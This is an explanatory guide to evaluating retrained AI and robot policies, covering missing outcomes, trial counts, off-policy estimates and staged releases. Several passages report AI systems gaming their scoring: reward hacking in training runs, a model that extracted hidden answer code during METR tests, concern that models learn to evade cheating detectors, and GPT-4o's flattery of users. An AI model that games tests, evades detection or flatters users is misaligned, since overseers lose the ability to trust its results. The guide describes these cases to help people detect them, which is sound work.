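Developers can also withhold the system from a randomly chosen group. In the septic shock example, they would find that the untreated risk is still 40% by tracking patients whose doctors don't see the predictions. But about 30 of every 100 such patients would suffer a shock that early treatment could have prevented, which is hard to justify once doctors know that the model works.

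Balcarcel and colleagues suggest assigning whole hospitals or teams at random to work with or without a model. They warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Another approach is to record the treatment and train the model to predict what would happen with and without it. This uses every patient's data, but it can mislead if doctors chose the treatment for reasons missing from the records. It also requires hospitals to log which decisions a prediction influenced, which is what the researchers behind the 130,000-admission simulation recommend in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

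### Filling in the missing outcomes

When experiments are impractical, people can estimate what would have happened. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes how lenders do this for rejected applicants, which is called *reject inference*. Extrapolating from approved applicants is easy but works only if the two groups behave alike.

Experts can instead label a sample of the unchosen cases. This works better for some tasks than others. A programmer can judge a suppressed suggestion in seconds, but a loan officer can only guess whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The 2018 paper on expert consistency proposes filling in missing labels with experts' past decisions in cases where they reliably agree. This requires no new labels, but if the experts share a prejudice, the filled-in labels will contain it and the model will learn it.

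A system can also learn from differences between experts. If a lender randomly assigns applicants to loan officers, a lenient officer will approve some people whom a strict one would have rejected. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences as a natural experiment and tests the idea on 10,459 home loans with ten simulated officers. The lender doesn't deliberately make bad loans, but it learns nothing about applicants whom even the most lenient officer rejects.

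Valdrighi and colleagues avoid guessing a single outcome. Their method needs only a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for each rejected applicant's chance of repayment, and it trains the model against a cautious estimate of the loss within those limits. For a common type of model, one round of retraining then ends at most

$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-O)(u-l)\right]$$

away from the result with complete data. $O$ is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for rejected ones, $R$ limits the size of the input data, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. If the lender rejects 40% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the average is 0.4. Limits 20 percentage points apart reduce it to 0.08. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. A real lender would still need a trustworthy source for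 the limits, and if the true chance of repayment lies outside them, the guarantee no longer holds.

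## Testing whether the system has improved

Before developers replace the policy in service with a retrained one, they need evidence that the new policy does the job better. A higher reward isn't enough, because training raises the reward whether the policy learns the task or learns to exploit flaws in the scoring. Developers should therefore judge the system by a measure that wasn't used in training.

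To test the packing robot, the developers could weigh the closed box. A box without its cable is too light, even if the lid is shut and the operator has passed the attempt. Weighing won't reveal a scratched phone, so someone should also open a few boxes. If the developers later add the weight to the reward, they need a new measure, because the robot could learn to pack a second manual instead of the cable. The measure also becomes less reliable, though more slowly, if they repeatedly use it to choose the best version of the system.

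*Learning from Fleet Experience* tested its system on two robots that had collected none of the training data. The test was still not fully independent, because people's pass-or-fail verdicts were used both to select the training data and to score the test. If people tend to overlook a fault, attempts with that fault would count as successes in both the training data and the test results.

### When the reward and the result diverge

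*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run with a 2-billion-parameter model in which the reward rose steadily while the score from an independent judge fell. The rate of reward hacking reached 42.6%. The gains in reward came disproportionately from answers that the judge rejected, so developers should read the answers whose reward rose most.

Reward can diverge from actual quality late in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave the scorer known biases, such as a preference for self-praise. After a certain point, the reward kept rising while the score without the bias fell or levelled off. That point varied widely between runs, and in two settings it never came. A single check halfway through training could miss the problem.

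Developers usually watch the reward and the policy's distance from the reference policy. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), neither measure reveals over-optimisation, and developers often skip a separate evaluation or run it only on the final version. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training language models on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) reports a case in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

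Tests also need to measure side effects separately from reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that is rewarded for providing coverage to users and hovers near them until its battery is dangerously low. Logging the battery level would reveal the problem.

An independent measure that stays flat is harder to interpret than one that falls. The policy may have learned only how to get higher marks from the scorer, or the test may be too small to detect a real gain.

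### How many trials a comparison needs

On phone packing, the fleet's policy succeeded in 95 of 120 trials before practice and in 118 of 120 after practice with 96 robots. A *confidence interval* shows how precisely such a result pins down the true success rate. The fleet study used the Wilson interval, for which *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) gives the formula:

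$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of successes, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z = 1.96$ gives an interval that contains the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval is 71.1% to 85.5% for 95 successes and 94.1% to 99.5% for 118. The intervals don't overlap, which is strong evidence that the success rate improved.

The gain from enlarging the fleet from 64 to 96 robots is much less certain. The policies for these two fleet sizes succeeded 114 and 118 times. If they were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur 28% of the time.

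*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) points out that overlapping intervals don't prove that two policies are equal. If one policy succeeds in 96 of 120 trials and another in 108 of 120, their intervals overlap between 83% and 86%, but a direct comparison shows a significant difference at the 5% level.

Developers can work out the number of trials in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each version needs about

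$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trials. The last column assumes one robot that makes an attempt every four minutes.

| True success rates | Trials per version | Robot time for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 79% and 98% | 40 | 5 hours |
| 60% and 70% | 353 | 2 days |
| 90% and 95% | 432 | 2.4 days |
| 95% and 97% | 1,503 | 8 days |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,670 | 26 days |

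*Physical AI* gives 356 for the second row because it uses a slightly different formula. The better a system gets, the longer it takes to prove the next improvement. The 96 robots could run 3,000 trials in about two hours, but this would test the policy on the same machines that trained it.

Many published tests are far smaller. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 report the number of trials behind their success rates. A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true success rate of 83.2%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to detect differences of less than 10 percentage points. By the formula above, 100 is too few, because 100 trials of each system would detect a difference between 50% and 60% only about 30% of the time.

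Picking the best of several versions also inflates the result. If ten policies all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 20 trials, the best will score about 93% on average. The winner therefore needs a new set of trials. Verma describes a ranking based on 36 examples that changed when the test grew to 500.

Some methods need fewer trials. Stopping an ordinary test as soon as the difference looks significant produces too many false alarms, but *sequential tests* are designed to let evaluators check the data repeatedly. *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded scores, which contain more information than a pass or fail. In *A Careful Examination*, success rates distinguished two kinds of policy on two of five long real-world tasks, while the share of steps completed distinguished them on four. A graded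 score can't replace the success rate, though, because a robot that completes nine of ten packing steps still hasn't finished the task.

### What counts as a success

More trials don't help if the scoring favours one version. *A Careful Examination*, from the Toyota Research Institute, hid from the scorers which policy was running, randomised the order of the policies, and used an image overlay to give each policy the same starting scene. Other reviewers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts and disagreed with 2.31% of the success verdicts. A gain from 95% to 97% is about the same size, so a slight bias in the verdicts could create or hide it.

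The definition of success matters far more for some systems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and published the results in June. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

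| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Even the lowest depends on how much cheating METR detected, because undetected cheating counts as success.

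### Estimating a new policy from old records

Trials take time, and failed ones can cause damage. If the old policy's log includes the probability of each action it took, developers can estimate how the new policy would have done. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the method, *importance sampling*. For a single decision, it estimates the new policy's average reward as

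$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the recorded reward, and the weight $w_i$ is larger than 1 if the new policy would choose the recorded action more often than the old one did.

Suppose the old policy used a firm grip in 750 of 1,000 hand-overs and a loose grip in the other 250. The firm grip succeeded 675 times and the loose grip 125 times, for an overall success rate of 80%. The new policy would grip firmly 95% of the time, so each firm grip gets a weight of 0.95/0.75 = 1.27 and each loose grip a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Without new trials, the new policy's estimated success rate is (675 × 1.27 + 125 × 0.2)/1,000, or about 88%.

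Now suppose the old policy gripped firmly only 1% of the time. Each firm grip gets a weight of 95, and about ten of them determine almost the whole estimate. If there happen to be 13 firm grips and 12 succeed, the estimated success rate is about 117%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ prevents impossible values, but the estimate still depends almost entirely on those 13 grips.

The *effective sample size* reveals this problem:

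$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The 1,000 records are worth about 824 in the first case and about 11 in the second. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate when this effective number of records is below 1% of the log. The second case would narrowly pass, so the rule catches only the worst failures.

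If the old policy never took an action, its log has no data on what that action would have led to. Discarding or limiting extreme weights makes the estimate steadier but typically changes which cases it applies to (*DOLCE*, 2025). When people made the recorded decisions, the probability of each decision is usually unknown. An expert then has to judge whether the old and new behaviour overlap enough, according to *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021).

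Long episodes make the estimate less reliable, because the weights multiply. With 20 choices like the one in the first case, 1,000 episodes give an effective sample of only about 21. Bossens (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, reduces the problem by leaving certain situations out of the weight. Even so, weighting logged episodes suits code suggestions better than robot arms, which make thousands of choices per episode. It also estimates only the reward in the log, so it would favour a flattering model if that reward came from users' ratings.

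### From the test bench to daily use

A careful release takes six steps:

1. Test the new version on machines and in conditions that contributed no training data.
2. Repeat the tests of what the old version could do.
3. Have experts examine a random sample of the attempts that the scorer passed.
4. Run the new version in *shadow*, where it receives real inputs and computes actions while the old version stays in control.
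5. Release it to a small, randomly chosen share of users or robots.
6. Return to the old version if failures reach a threshold fixed beforehand.

Testing on unseen machines can show that a policy has adapted to particular hardware, as the stool-assembly policy trained on one robot's corrections may have done. But two test robots are very few. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one phone-charging policy succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on the first and 28 of 60 on the second, so its average of 59.2% is a poor guide to how it would perform on a third. Developers also choose which conditions to vary. The Toyota researchers preferred changes that were easy to set up and avoided those that would make many attempts fail. That makes sense for comparing policies, but developers need to know about those failures before a release.

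Repeating old tests catches lost skills, as when fine-tuning left the navigation model almost unable to follow reworded directions. With 200 tests at the 5% level, about five will show a significant decline by chance, so developers should rerun any test that shows one before rejecting a version. Old tests also miss faults that nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Experts can catch false passes by reviewing a sample of the passes. If 5% of passes are false, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, but if only 0.5% are false, the chance is 26%. Xiaomi's developers regularly examined their agents' records while training the language models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), and confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. But an automatic grader also set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero, so the models were trained against the grader. The low count could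 mean that the models cheated less or that they cheated in ways the grader missed. METR has a similar concern that future models with far fewer visible faults may have learned to evade detection.

A shadow run reveals crashes, slow responses and odd choices on real inputs without putting anyone at risk. It can't show what the new version's actions would lead to, because the old version is still in control.

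Releasing a new version to a limited group of users shows its consequences, and comparing that group with users who still have the old version separates those consequences from the effects of other changes. But a harm that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 sessions. A small trial also misses faults that users like, as happened with GPT-4o.

Setting the rollback threshold in advance keeps developers from explaining away bad results. Suppose the old version fails in 2% of jobs, and the developers decide to withdraw the new one if it reaches 30 failures within its first 1,000 jobs. They would withdraw it only about 2% of the time if it is as good as the old one, and about 95% of the time if it fails twice as often. The threshold can't undo harm that has already happened, and it covers only the failures that somebody counts.

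OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions no such threshold for GPT-4o. The company completed the release on a Friday and saw by Sunday that the model's behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, a policy under which the expert testers' doubts could have stopped this update. It also plans to add an optional early test phase for some releases.

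### Warning signs

Several of the first checks in this table come from Verma's guide to failing training runs.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, independent measure falls | Reward hacking or over-optimisation | Read the attempts whose reward rose most; test earlier versions |
| Reward rises, independent measure stays flat | Scorer passes failures; test too small | Have experts rescore a random sample; calculate the trials needed |
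| Reward stays at zero | No successes; scorer can't read the answers | Score a known correct attempt; look for any variation within groups |
| Reward is above zero, but the success rate stays flat | Task out of reach; full successes too rare | Count successes over many attempts; add teaching or easier tasks |
| Attempts become very similar | Policy has settled on one method too early | Compare the variety and length of attempts with earlier versions |
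| Predictions on held-back recordings improve, performance gets worse | Policy relies on a false cue | Hide the suspected cue and run the policy again |
| Results differ widely between machines | Training data from too few machines | Test on more machines and report each one separately |
| A repeated test gives a different ranking | Too few trials; changed settings or scoring | Rerun both versions with identical settings and more trials |
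| Estimate from logs is far better than the limited release | New policy acts in ways the old one rarely did | Calculate the effective sample size |
| User ratings rise while experts have doubts | Flattery or manipulation | Delay the release; get scores from people outside the conversation |
| Detected cheating falls to almost zero | Real improvement, or cheating that the detector misses | Use a detector that played no part in training; have people read a sample |
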